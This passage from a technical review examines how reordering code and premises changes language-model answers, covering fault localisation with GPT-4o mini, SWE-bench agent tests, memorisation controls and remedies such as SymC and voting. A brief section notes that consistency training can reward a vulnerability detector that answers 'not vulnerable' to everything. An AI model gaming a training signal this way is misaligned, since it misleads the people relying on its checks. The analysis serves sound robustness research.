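DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern. On a set of Python faults, GPT-4o mini ranked the faulty method first about 33% of the time with the best order and 2.6% with the worst.

The effect also appeared in short prompts. In the shortest quarter of the Java prompts, which had six methods on average, reversing the best order lowered accuracy from 78.98% to 43.95%. In the next quarter, with about 20 methods, accuracy fell from 62.02% to 15.50%. The reversal therefore made at least 44% of the model's right answers wrong in the shortest prompts and at least 75% in the next group.

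Rafi and colleagues saw little difference between prompt lengths, but they compared falls in percentage points. The loss seems to grow with length when measured as a share of the right answers. The two groups cover 286 of the 501 faults. If all the figures come from the same runs, accuracy on the other 215 faults fell from about 39% to 4%, which means roughly nine in ten right answers were lost.

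GPT-4o mini made some use of the code. Even when the faulty method came last, the model did much better than a random guess among six methods, which is right about 17% of the time.

### Orders built with the answer in hand

Putting the faulty method first or last requires already knowing which method is faulty. Comparing these two extreme orders shows how much order can change the score, but a tester needs random orders to measure the effect of a typical one.

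Rafi and colleagues report a mean of 106.33 for one fixed random order and 96.33 for three different shuffles. These figures appear to be counts out of the 501 faults, or 21.2% and 19.2%. The worst order scored 19.4%, so a random order was about as bad as the worst one. Most of the 38-point gap between the best and worst orders therefore comes from having the answer first.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model finds a share k of the faults by analysing the code, whatever the order, and names the first method in the list for a share f of the rest. It then scores k + (1 − k)f when the faulty method comes first and k when it comes last. The scores of 57.4% and 19.4% give k ≈ 0.19 and f ≈ 0.47. In a long random list the faulty method rarely comes first, so the model should score only slightly above 19%, and it did. The top-three results show that this explanation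 is too simple, because the reversed order did worse there than a random one.

The 95% interval was ±11.78 faults for the three shuffles and ±5.56 for the fixed order. The researchers conclude that random ordering makes the results less stable, but some of the extra variation may come from the temperature setting. They ran the shuffles at temperature 0.3, which lets the model sometimes pick a less probable token, and the fixed order at temperature 0. The 11.78 faults are only 2.4% of the total, though which faults the model found could have changed more than the totals did.

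Rafi and colleagues take the results as a sign that models rely on surface patterns more than on the meaning of code. The model may instead have treated the order as a hint. Debugging tools usually list the most suspicious method first, and the prompt didn't specify how its list was sorted. Telling the model that the order was random would have tested this.

A developer could use some of the orders in the study. Accuracy was 32.5% with the methods sorted from longest to shortest, and 48.3% with an order from DepGraph, a neural network trained to rank suspicious methods. However, DepGraph's own first choice was right for 299 faults, while GPT-4o mini was right for only 242 after reading the same ranking. The model improved on Ochiai, a simpler statistical ranking, raising the number of faults correctly identified from 101 to 164.

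The researchers also gave the model the list in pieces, including its ranking so far with each new piece. With 50 methods at a time, it scored 55.5% for the best order and 33.9% for the worst. With ten at a time, it scored 43.3% and 42.1%. The smaller pieces reduced the gap from 21.6 percentage points to 1.2, partly because the score for the best order fell.

These Java projects are well known, so the model might have recognised the faulty methods from its training data. To check, the researchers renamed the methods and repeated the test with 50 methods at a time. The scores were 50.5% and 30.3%, a gap of 20 points. Memory of the names therefore can't explain the effect of order, although the code inside the methods was still recognisable.

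Order can matter much less in other tasks. *Beyond More Context* (2025) tested prompts that give a model several files to help it complete a piece of code. Putting the most relevant file last instead of first improved the Python results by 3% and made no measurable difference for Kotlin. One possible cause is truncation rather than the model itself. If a prompt is too long and software cuts part of it off, the order determines which file loses text.

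Some researchers now shuffle methods as a routine precaution. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (2025), for example, shuffles them within each class. Shuffling prevents one fixed order from favouring the same method throughout a test, but each answer can still depend on the order the model was given.

### Shuffled functions in Java programs

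In *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, Haroon, Gill and colleagues (2025) reordered functions inside program files. They planted faults in 670 Java and 637 Python programs, which averaged about 250 lines. A typical fault made a loop run one step too far or changed `a + b` to `a - b`. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received each program with a description of what it should do and had to give the line number of the fault.

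When a model found a fault, the researchers changed the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again. They tracked the faulty line as it moved. They could shuffle functions only in Java, because each Python program contained a single function.

Shuffling lowered accuracy by 83%. Since the second round included only faults that the model had already found, this amounts to an invariance failure of 83%, with 17% of the right answers surviving. The paper's first version gives these survival rates for the other changes:

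- misleading variable names: 28.7%
- misleading comments: 24.55%
- dead code: 18.5%

Shuffling was no more damaging than the other changes when compared with the average for Java. Its figure is the worst of the four, but the other three are averages across Java and Python, and the models did far worse in Java. When each change was applied once, the models kept an average of 14.79% of their right answers in Java and 43.03% in Python.

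It is also unclear how much of the 83% is due to order. Haroon and colleagues do not describe rerunning the unchanged programs, and most of the models seldom found the Java faults even before the reordering. GPT-4o, for example, found 15.41% of the swapped arithmetic operators. A model that narrowed each fault down to six plausible lines and picked one at random would succeed 17% of the time. If asked again about the programs it got right, it would fail on 83% of them even if nothing had changed. The real models were probably more consistent than this, but measuring how much more would require rerunning the unchanged programs.

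### Where in a file the models found faults

Haroon and colleagues planted faults in all four quarters of the programs' lines. Of the faults the models located correctly, 60% were in the first quarter and 13% in the last. If each quarter had the same number of planted faults, the models were more than four times as likely to find a fault in the first quarter as in the last.

This pattern may account for part of the loss after shuffling. Most faults that reached the second round started near the top, so a random shuffle tended to move them down. The models had missed most of the faults that a shuffle would have moved up, and the researchers didn't test those again. The experiment therefore measured the losses from shuffling but none of the gains, so accuracy over all shuffled programs may have fallen by much less than 83%.

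If the model must give a line number but the program's lines aren't numbered, it has to count them, and a mistake becomes more likely further down the file. A model could identify the right statement and still answer 212 instead of 214. Asking for the text of the faulty line as well would separate errors in counting from errors in understanding.

### Reordered files in software repositories

Unlike the models in the experiments above, a coding agent chooses what to read. It is a language model that can search a project, open files, edit code and run tests. *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, from September 2026, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users reported in public Python projects. The agent has to fix each problem, and the project's tests determine whether it succeeded.

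The study reworded the problem report, renamed files and code, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the fix. To reorder a file, it drew a random valid order of the definitions. It made three versions of every task with different random seeds and averaged the results.

After a project was reordered, every test that had passed before still had to pass, and the tests that expose the reported bug still had to fail. The second condition is necessary because reordering can fix a bug by accident. For example, if a Python file defines `parse` twice, Python uses the later definition. If only that definition is broken, swapping the two would fix the program before the agent started.

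The table shows the share of problems that each model solved.

| Model | Original | Definitions reordered | Names changed | Code near the fix rewritten | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 43.4% | 40.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 43.0% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 72.0% | 66.8% | 70.0% | 66.8% |

Reordering alone lowered the score by 3.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.6 for GPT 5.1 and 0.8 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which are net losses of about 17, 8 and 4 problems out of 500. Only the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant at the 5% level. If reordering had no effect, there would be a 14% chance of at least one of three independent comparisons reaching that level. All three scores fell, so a small effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest.

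After reordering, GPT-5.4-mini also took 17.9% more actions per problem, and its input rose by 61.9%, from 65,905 to 106,676 tokens. Input rose by 14.4% for GPT 5.1 and 5.0% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, but neither increase was significant.

Renaming had a much larger effect, lowering the three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Input tokens rose by 108% for GPT-5.4-mini, 162% for GPT 5.1 and 218% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. For DeepSeek, all four changes together lowered the score no more than renaming alone did.

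The study also found that reordering had small effects on answers to questions about code. On 144 questions about three other projects, reordering lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.35 to 69.30 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.97 to 72.91. It increased their input tokens by 18.6% and 15.2%, respectively.

One likely reason for the small losses is that agents can search. In an example from the paper, an agent looking for a bug in the web framework Django searched for a pattern of method names and opened a file around the matching lines. This works wherever the method is in the file. GPT-4o mini had no search tool when it read its list of methods.

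To save computation, the researchers also limited the reordering to files that the reference fix changes. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that more than 80% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified need edits to just one file, so for most problems the agent saw one reordered file in an otherwise unchanged project.

Shuffling every file might cause larger losses, since an agent may read many files before it finds the right one. But the reordered file matters most. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the original problems, it opened only one file in 53.8% of the cases it solved.

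### Testing the memorisation explanation

SWE-bench Verified uses popular public projects, which models have probably seen many times in training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* attributes part of the agents' success to this familiarity. On this view, the agents did worse after the changes because the projects no longer looked like the versions seen in training.

The models do remember details of the projects. The researchers showed each model parts of a problem report without any access to the project, and human experts checked whether the answers contained details that weren't in the prompt. They found clear signs of leaked data in more than 65% of the problems for every model. In more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. But a model can remember a project without needing its functions to be in the original order, so these results don't show that memory caused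 the losses after reordering.

The researchers therefore ran a control with 110 problems that people had reported after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after the changes. The researchers concluded that the changes don't make the problems harder to solve, and that the losses on the older problems came from removing familiar cues.

The control used all four changes together, so it has no separate result for reordering. It is also too small to detect a modest effect. On the older problems, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes with all four changes and 7% with reordering alone. The same proportions of 19 successes would be four or five problems for the four changes and one or two for reordering. Even if only four problems had gone from solved to unsolved and four others from unsolved to solved, the 95% interval for the change in score would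 be about ±5 points, so a real loss of 3.4 points could easily go unnoticed.

The control used new problems, but some came from long-standing, widely used projects, where the paper notes that the extra work was greater. The model had probably been trained on these projects, so their names and layout would have been familiar. A cleaner control would use projects that didn't exist when the model was trained.

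The four changes made GPT-5.4-mini read 255% more input tokens on the older problems but only 22% more on the newer ones. This difference does favour the memory explanation, since familiarity with the older problems would produce it. However, renaming probably caused most of the increase on the older problems, so the difference is weak evidence about reordering.

Renaming also removes information that doesn't depend on familiarity with the project. In one example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. Even a programmer who has never seen the project can infer from the old name that the class has to do with database queries, while the new name suggests accounting. Some of the loss after renaming may therefore come from less helpful names.

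The researchers also tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leaked data. Its score fell from 56.7% to 42.3% after all four changes, the largest drop in points of any model, but the relative loss was 25%, only slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini's 24% on the full set. A comparison with the same model's results on the other 200 problems would be more informative.

Li and colleagues attribute a similar result to weak reasoning across files rather than lost familiarity. They routed each import through a chain of extra files, hid the file that needed fixing among near-copies, and moved constants into separate data files. These changes were designed to preserve behaviour, but none of them is a reordering. Across eight models, the average share of problems solved fell from 66.80% to 49.78%. The changes would also make more work for a programmer who had never seen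 the project, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether memory played a part.

Reordering adds no files and leaves every name intact, which makes it a better test of memory than renaming or the changes in *RepoMirage*. It can still create extra work, because programmers tend to keep related functions together and a random order scatters them. An agent that opens the lines around a function may then see unrelated code and have to look elsewhere for the helper it needs. This could make GPT-5.4-mini read more even in a project that was new to it.

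The records from the memory test could help separate these explanations. If memory is the cause, reordering should do the most harm on problems where the model recalled the files or the fix. If scattered functions are the cause, the harm should be similar whether or not the model recalled anything. A tester could also compare a random order, which would scatter related functions, with a new order that keeps them together. Both would differ from the version in the training data.

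## Why order affects the answer, and what reduces the effect

Reordering a program can change several things at once. It moves code to a new place in the input, breaks up a familiar layout and changes which lines are next to each other. It can also put a function's definition below the code that calls it. Any of these changes could make a model get a question wrong that it had answered correctly before, and they need different remedies.

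### Four explanations and how to separate them

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is right | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain positions | Errors depend on where the relevant code is, even if its internal order stays the same | Shift irrelevant code from above the relevant functions to below them |
| Memory of a familiar layout | Reordering does harm in well-known programs but not in new ones | Reorder unpublished programs of similar size and difficulty |
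| Difficulty when a definition follows its use | Errors rise when a function is below its caller | Exchange the two functions without moving anything else, then vary only the distance between them |
| Reliance on surface patterns | The answer follows names, comments and neighbouring text | Remove those cues from both versions and repeat the reordering |

Suppose a file has ten functions of equal length and only two matter, `tax` and the function it calls, `rate`, which are in third and fourth place. Moving both to eighth and ninth place tests the effect of position. Swapping them tests whether the model has trouble when a definition follows its use. Putting them in third and ninth place tests the effect of distance, but it also changes the position of one of them, so the tester needs the position results to interpret the distance result.

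Memorization is harder to isolate, because a new program can still come from a project in the model's training data, as in the control in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*.

*Style, Not Self* (2026), which studies whether models can recognise which model wrote a piece of code, describes a suitable way to remove surface cues. Its tool deletes comments and type annotations, renames local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and prints the code again from its syntax tree. If reordering then does less harm, the model was probably using something the tool removed, such as a comment that ended up beside the wrong line. The tool also needs checking, since the researchers had to correct theirs twice, once because it missed some names and once because it broke imports inside functions.

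More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

### Functions with random names

Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, ran an experiment that separates most of these causes. In its two-step version, the model had to complete the last line of code like this:

```python
def key(): return value()
def value(): return "xdfgew"
assert key() ==
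```

The correct completion is `"xdfgew"`, whichever definition comes first. The actual prompts used random strings for the function names and return values, so memory of a familiar program couldn't help. Unrelated functions filled the prompt to about 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. For each `key` function, the researchers kept this filler the same while varying the relevant functions' position, order and distance from each other.

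When `key` is above `value`, as here, the code contains a forward reference, which is a call to a function defined later in the prompt. Forward references lowered the accuracy of all eight models in most conditions. The drops reached 44.9% for StarCoderBase-7B, 19.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.3% for GPT-4o. In a three-step version, some models did better with one forward reference than with none, then worse with more.

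A likely reason is that these models process text in one direction. While a model processes the call to `value`, it can use only earlier tokens, so it can connect the call to the string at that point only if `value` is defined first.

The distance between the functions had a less consistent effect. It made little difference to the two GPT-4o models. The three StarCoderBase models got worse as the functions moved apart, but only when there was a forward reference. The other three models did well when the functions were very close together or at opposite ends of the prompt, and worse in between.

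The effect of position had a clear mechanical cause in two models, Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B. Both use a sliding window, which lets each token draw directly on only the last 4,096 tokens. In prompts of 8,000 tokens, they failed even a one-step task if the function was more than about 4,000 tokens from the end. When the researchers changed Mistral's window to 2,048 tokens, the point of failure moved with it.

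About a fifth of the wrong answers in prompts with decoy functions were strings that a decoy returned. This is consistent with reliance on surface patterns, because those strings looked like answers.

The scoring was lenient, since a task counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. A model that succeeds half the time on a single attempt would score 87.5%, so the drops may be larger for a tool that gets only one attempt.

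Assogba and Ren also used ordinary program analysis to find which functions call which, and added this information to the prompt as comments. Accuracy on the multi-step tasks rose by up to three times. This method needs no training and leaves the program's order visible, so it shouldn't stop the model from noticing harmful reorderings. However, all of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may gain less.

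### Reordered premises in logic

The best-known study of order and reasoning, *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024), uses logic instead of code. The models received some facts and a list of rules, such as "If A then B" and "If B then C", and had to prove a conclusion. The order of the rules doesn't affect what follows from them.

In the forward order, the rules appear as the proof uses them (Kendall's τ = 1), and the backward order is the reverse (τ = −1). The researchers wrote 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules. They gave every problem five orders and added 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules, which made 27,000 versions. An answer counted as right only if every step of the proof was valid. These are the results for 12 rules with no irrelevant ones:

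| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Forward (τ = 1) | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| τ = 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| τ = 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% |
| τ = −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% |
| Backward (τ = −1) | 84.0% | 57.5% |

PaLM 2-L gave over a third fewer right answers in the backward order than in the forward order. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 30.0% in the forward order to 2.0% or less in the other orders. PaLM 2-L's most common error was using a fact that the problem didn't contain, which it did in 8.5% of its answers in the forward order and 30.0% in the backward order. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to apply the rules in the order they appear in the text, and invent a missing fact when the next rule doesn't yet apply.

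They also tested the effect of order separately from that of position. With eight relevant rules and ten irrelevant ones, they moved the relevant rules as a block to the beginning, middle or end. Across the three positions, PaLM 2-L scored 67–68% with the block in forward order and 39–40% with it in backward order, so order changed the score by about 28 points and position by at most one. But no problem was longer than 300 tokens, so position could still matter in a long source file.

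In a second experiment, they reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. The published percentages imply that it lost 21 right answers and gained 1, while GPT-3.5-turbo lost 52 and gained 18. These figures don't describe typical orders, because the researchers found candidates with a program that tried different orders until a model failed. They then rewrote the problems by hand, changing the wording slightly where grammar required it.

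### How far the comparison with code goes

Premises, like program statements, can often change places without changing the answer. But every order of a set of premises is valid, so five premises have 120 valid orders, whereas the five-statement function that computes `spread` has only eight. A premise also stays true throughout a proof, while a later statement can overwrite a variable.

The most important difference is that a reader can work through validly ordered statements from top to bottom, because each value exists before another statement uses it. The backward order in the logic problems doesn't allow this. Function definitions are more like the logic problems, because a function can be defined after its caller. The study therefore suggests that models may have trouble with reordered definitions, but it doesn't show how much swapping two independent assignments will hurt their performance.

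### Order effects in newer models

Three studies from September and October 2026 show that order still affects newer models, although none of them is about code. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models sets of 2,000 short items, each belonging to one of two categories, and asked which category was more common. The split was always 1,100 to 900. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst arrangements of the items. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, and two other models had gaps of about 90 points.

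The models usually did best when the majority items came first. The researchers read 222 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers and found that 72% mainly mentioned consecutive items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. Telling three of the models to process every item, or to count in groups, didn't reliably help. This is good evidence of a bias toward early positions in very long lists. But the arrangements were deliberately extreme, and few questions about a program require counting 2,000 separate items.

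*Lost in Reordering* (2026) pseudorandomly reordered mathematics questions in Hindi and Malayalam. Accuracy fell from 66.49% to 33.41% in one case, but only from 44.96% to 42.15% in another.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that reshuffling premises changed GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence above that order matters, because the premises were already in random order. Reshuffling them would leave average accuracy about the same even if the models did much better with a forward order. Each question could also be answered from a single well-chosen premise, without following the whole chain.

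The same study tested whether more reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 answered questions about the order of up to 1,024 names, first with the original premises and then with the premises reshuffled and reworded. Without reasoning, its two answers agreed 79.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort. High effort used about 2,000 reasoning tokens for the original version and 3,500 for the reworded one. In a separate test with 2,048 names, agreement at high effort was only 67.0%. Reasoning is the easiest remedy to try on a current chatbot because it requires no access to the model, but it doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

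### SymC: building the rule into the network

Pei and colleagues instead built SymC, a transformer of about 68 million parameters whose design prevents safe reorderings from changing its answer. They describe these reorderings as a symmetry group, which is a set of changes that includes making no change, the reverse of each change, and the combined effect of making any two changes in succession.

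Let G be a group of permutations of a program's statements that preserve its behaviour. One part of the network, r, turns the statements of a program c into vectors, and another part, p, turns the vectors into an answer. The design requires that, for every g in G,

r(g·c) = g·r(c)
p(g·e) = p(e), for any vectors e.

The first condition, equivariance, means that reordering the statements reorders their vectors in the same way without changing them. The second, invariance, means that the order of the vectors doesn't affect the answer, and averaging the vectors satisfies it. Together, the two conditions give p(r(g·c)) = p(g·r(c)) = p(r(c)), so reordering the statements doesn't change the answer.

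The difficult part is r. In a transformer's attention layer, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network compares the token's query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Without information about position, this calculation would treat a program as an unordered collection of tokens, so even reorderings that change what the program does would have no effect. Ordinary transformers add each token's position, but then reorderings that preserve the program's behavior can also change the result.

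SymC adds distances in the dependence graph instead:

attention weights = softmax(scores + D),

where softmax is the function that makes the weights add up to 1. To fill in D, the system takes each pair of statements, finds their lowest common ancestor in the graph, and measures the longest path from it to each of the two. In the five-statement function, the lowest common ancestor of `n` and `spread` is `n` itself, so the two lengths are 0 and 2. Half of the attention heads (parallel copies of the calculation) use the first length and half use the second. The network also receives the number of arrows into and out of each statement. It numbers tokens only within a statement, starting again from 1 each time, so it can tell `a - b` from `b - a`.

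This design can still distinguish reorderings that change what the program does. In `prev = cur; cur = nxt`, the arrow runs from the first assignment to the second. Swapping them reverses the arrow and changes the distances, so SymC receives a different input.

### Which orders the proof covers

The group in the proof consists of the graph's automorphisms, the permutations of its nodes that preserve every arrow. The five-statement function has arrows from `n` and `total` to `mean`, and from `mean` and `top` to `spread`. Swapping `n` and `total` preserves these arrows. No other swap does, because `top` is the only statement without incoming arrows that leads directly to `spread`. The group therefore contains only this swap and the permutation that changes nothing, which account for only two of the eight valid orders.

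Every automorphism gives a valid order, but many valid orders, such as the one made by moving `top` to the front, don't come from an automorphism. The full set of safe changes generally isn't a group, because two safe changes can combine into an unsafe one. Starting from `n, total, top, mean`, swapping the second and third statements is safe, and so is swapping the third and fourth. Doing both in that order gives `n, top, mean, total`, which computes `mean` before `total` exists.

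SymC's design seems to handle more reorderings than its proof covers. The network receives only each statement's tokens and its place in the graph, not its position in the function. If the analysis produces the same arrows and distances for all eight orders, SymC should give the same answer for all eight.

An ideal graph would record how values pass along every path the program could take, but this would require too much computation. Pei and colleagues instead use the dependence graph, a cautious approximation that may contain extra arrows. Extra arrows are safe, but they can remove automorphisms. In the example, an extra arrow from `n` to `total` would remove the only exchange. This contradicts Pei and colleagues' argument that nothing is lost because a graph with more arrows has at least as many automorphisms.

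A missing arrow is more serious. If the analysis overlooks the counter inside `next_id`, it treats `a = next_id()` and `b = next_id()` as independent, and the design forces SymC to give the same answer for both orders, even when the right answers differ.

### How well SymC worked

Pei and colleagues trained SymC to predict the names of Java functions and tested it on Hadoop, a project they had left out of the training set. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the words of the predicted and actual names, and the share of predictions that changed after one or four swaps of two statements.

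| Model | F1 before | F1 after four swaps | Changed after one swap | Changed after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% | 0% |
| WizardCoder 3B | 33.9 | 34.6 | 6% | 14% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31.7 | 31.4 | 19% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 42% | 43% |
| CodeT5 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 9% | 16% |
| GGNN | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4% | 7% |

Across nine other models, swaps changed 31.4% of predictions on average. F1 scores hardly moved, so improved predictions must have offset most of any that got worse. GGNN's predictions changed least often of the nine, but they were almost always wrong. The share of GPT-4's predictions that changed barely depended on the number of swaps, as one would expect if much of the change were random variation between runs. Rerunning GPT-4 on the unmodified functions would show how much of it was.

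In the results table, SymC's predictions changed in only one case, where 0.1% of them changed after two swaps. Rounding could be the cause, since the model uses 16-bit numbers and adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly.

SymC also did best at predicting whether a Java method was buggy, with an F1 of 68.8 against 67.1 for UniXcoder, whose answers changed in 2.9% of cases. On three tasks that use compiled programs, it beat PalmTree, a model for such code, by wide margins. For example, SymC scored 0.88 at recovering the types of a function's arguments, while PalmTree fell from 0.59 to 0.41 after reordering. On kinds of change that SymC hadn't seen in training, such as renaming, CodeLlama did about 10% better than SymC overall.

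To check that the distances mattered, the researchers replaced D and kept the rest of the network the same. The task was to predict which region of memory an instruction uses. SymC's F1 was 14.5% higher than with every entry of D set to the same value, and 36.4% higher than with ordinary relative positions. The version with equal entries has no information about the order of statements, yet it did better than the one with ordinary positions. Ignoring order therefore helps on this task, and the task can't show whether SymC handles harmful reorderings well. None of these experiments included harmful reorderings as a control.

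Pei and colleagues also show that other models' internal vectors spread out when statements are reordered. This isn't necessarily a fault, since *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can reason successfully about problems whose answers don't depend on order even when their internal representations do.

SymC's main drawback is that it needs a dependence graph for every input and a network designed to use it, so it can't simply be added to an existing chatbot. It also only analyses code, with code generation left for later work.

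### Training on several orders

A simpler approach is to show an existing model each training example in many different orders. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) applies this idea to small code models, using behaviour-preserving rewrites in general rather than only reordering. It reports greater robustness on tasks such as clone detection, with no loss of ordinary performance. It also warns that an earlier method trained on changes that could alter a program's behaviour or break its syntax. Training a model to treat the original and changed programs as equal would teach it to overlook real differences.

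Outside code, the method can backfire. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) shuffled the documents or worked examples in each prompt into eight orders. They measured consistency as the share of the eight answers that matched the most common one. The table gives accuracy followed by consistency for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training | SearchQA (questions about documents) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
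|---|---|---|
| One order per example | 58.72% / 81.21% | 22.85% / 56.78% |
| Eight orders per example | 56.34% / 86.45% | 14.36% / 58.00% |
| Reinforcement learning across orders | 62.51% / 84.72% | 23.19% / 58.47% |

Training on eight orders made the model's answers more consistent but less accurate, because it more often repeated the same wrong answer. It also required eight times as much training data. Fine-tuning on Strike's altered programs made code models more robust, but those programs also contained other changes besides reordering.

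### Rewarding consistency

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any procedure that encourages similar outputs for related inputs without requiring right answers. For code, it could minimise the average of

d(f(P₁), f(P₂)),

where P₁ and P₂ are two valid orders of a program, f is the model's output and d measures how different two outputs are. No one has to label the programs, which makes the method cheap. But a detector that answers "not vulnerable" to everything already has a perfect score. If P₁ and P₂ differ by a harmful reordering that the analysis failed to recognise, the training also rewards the model for missing it.

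The reinforcement learning in the last row of the table avoids the first problem by using right answers. The model answers all eight orders and earns R = 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Let R̄ be the average reward for the eight orders of one question, and b the average for all questions in the batch. Chu and colleagues combine two terms:

A = α(R̄ − b) + (1 − α)(R − R̄).

The first favours questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the second favours right answers over wrong ones to the same question. However, they set α to 0.5, which makes R̄ cancel and leaves A = (R − b)/2, so the method only rewards right answers relative to the batch average. It still raised both accuracy and consistency in most of their tests, which suggests that a tester may not need a separate reward for consistency, as long as the model has to be right in many orders.

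The gains were small, mostly under four points, and came from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The method also has to generate eight answers for every training question. For code, the training questions could include harmful reorderings, each with its own right answer, so that a model that ignored order would lose reward. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning on CETBench's mixture of harmless and harmful edits taught small models to tell most of them apart.

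*SemRep* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite programs. The model receives a reward if its new version compiles and passes the same tests as the original. A reordering that changes the program's behavior receives no reward if the tests detect the change. This can teach the model which changes are safe, but doesn't directly train it to answer questions consistently.

### Rewriting code into one standard order

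A tester can also remove differences in order before the model sees the program. One rule is to take the statements whose predecessors are already in place, pick the one that comes first alphabetically, and repeat. In the five-statement function, this gives `n, top, total, mean, spread` for all eight valid orders. A model that always gives the same output for the same text must then give the same answer for all eight.

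Putting programs into a standard form is an older idea than today's language models. *Genie* (2019) sorted interchangeable operands and listed input parameters alphabetically in programs for virtual assistants, and describes this standardisation as key to training the model that writes them. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) rewrites a program using a set of rules until no rule applies. It notes that the rules must be chosen so that this process eventually stops. For instance, a rule that swapped any two independent statements could keep swapping the same pair forever.

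Standardising the statement order takes little computation beyond the dependence analysis, and the model needs no changes. But the standard order may look unnatural, or the model may give a wrong answer for it. Renaming a variable can also change the alphabetical order, so the tool would have to standardise names first. For fault localisation, the tool must also translate the line number the model reports back to the original program.

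If the dependence graph is complete, the tool never moves a statement past one that it depends on, so a reordering that changes a program's behaviour stays distinct from the original. But a missing arrow can lead the tool to turn two programs that behave differently into the same text, and no model could then tell them apart. The tool may also change the behaviour of a program that nobody had reordered.

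### Voting over orders, and certified robustness

A tester can ask about several orders instead of one and take the most common answer. If a model is wrong on one of a program's eight valid orders, a vote over all eight gives the right answer, and a vote over five orders drawn at random, with repeats allowed, is wrong only 1.6% of the time. But if the model is wrong on five of the eight, a vote over five random draws is wrong 72% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a single draw. Voting therefore helps only if the model is right on most orders. When Hort and colleagues voted over other kinds of behaviour-preserving variants, both of their detectors became less accurate.

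If the dependence analysis produces the same graph each time, every valid starting order leads to the same set of orders, so a vote over that set can't depend on which one the programmer wrote. A reordering that changes the program's behavior leads to a different set, so the vote can still change when it should, unless the graph is missing an arrow. Before counting votes, the tester needs a way to decide which summaries agree and has to translate line numbers to a common order.

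*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses voting to obtain certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Its method, ENBECOME, makes many copies of a program, 100 in one experiment. In each copy, it randomly adds, replaces or deletes characters in 90% of the identifiers (the names the programmer chose), changing every occurrence of a name in the same way. The model labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.

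For defect detection, this method lowered the average success rate of attacks from 42.43% to 9.74%, while accuracy fell by only 0.29%. The guarantee covered changes to 1.63 identifiers on average. The method requires no retraining, but the model has to process every copy.

This guarantee doesn't cover reordering. Han and colleagues' proof considers only programs that an attacker can reach by changing identifiers, which leaves every statement in place. It therefore excludes reordered programs, even though a pure reordering alters no identifiers and would have size zero by their measure, which counts altered identifiers. A similar method for reordering would have to draw its copies from the program's valid orders. It wouldn't need a limit on the size of the change, because the set of copies is the same whichever valid order the tester starts from. If the tester sampled that set at random, they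 would still have to allow for the chance that two samples could produce different majorities.
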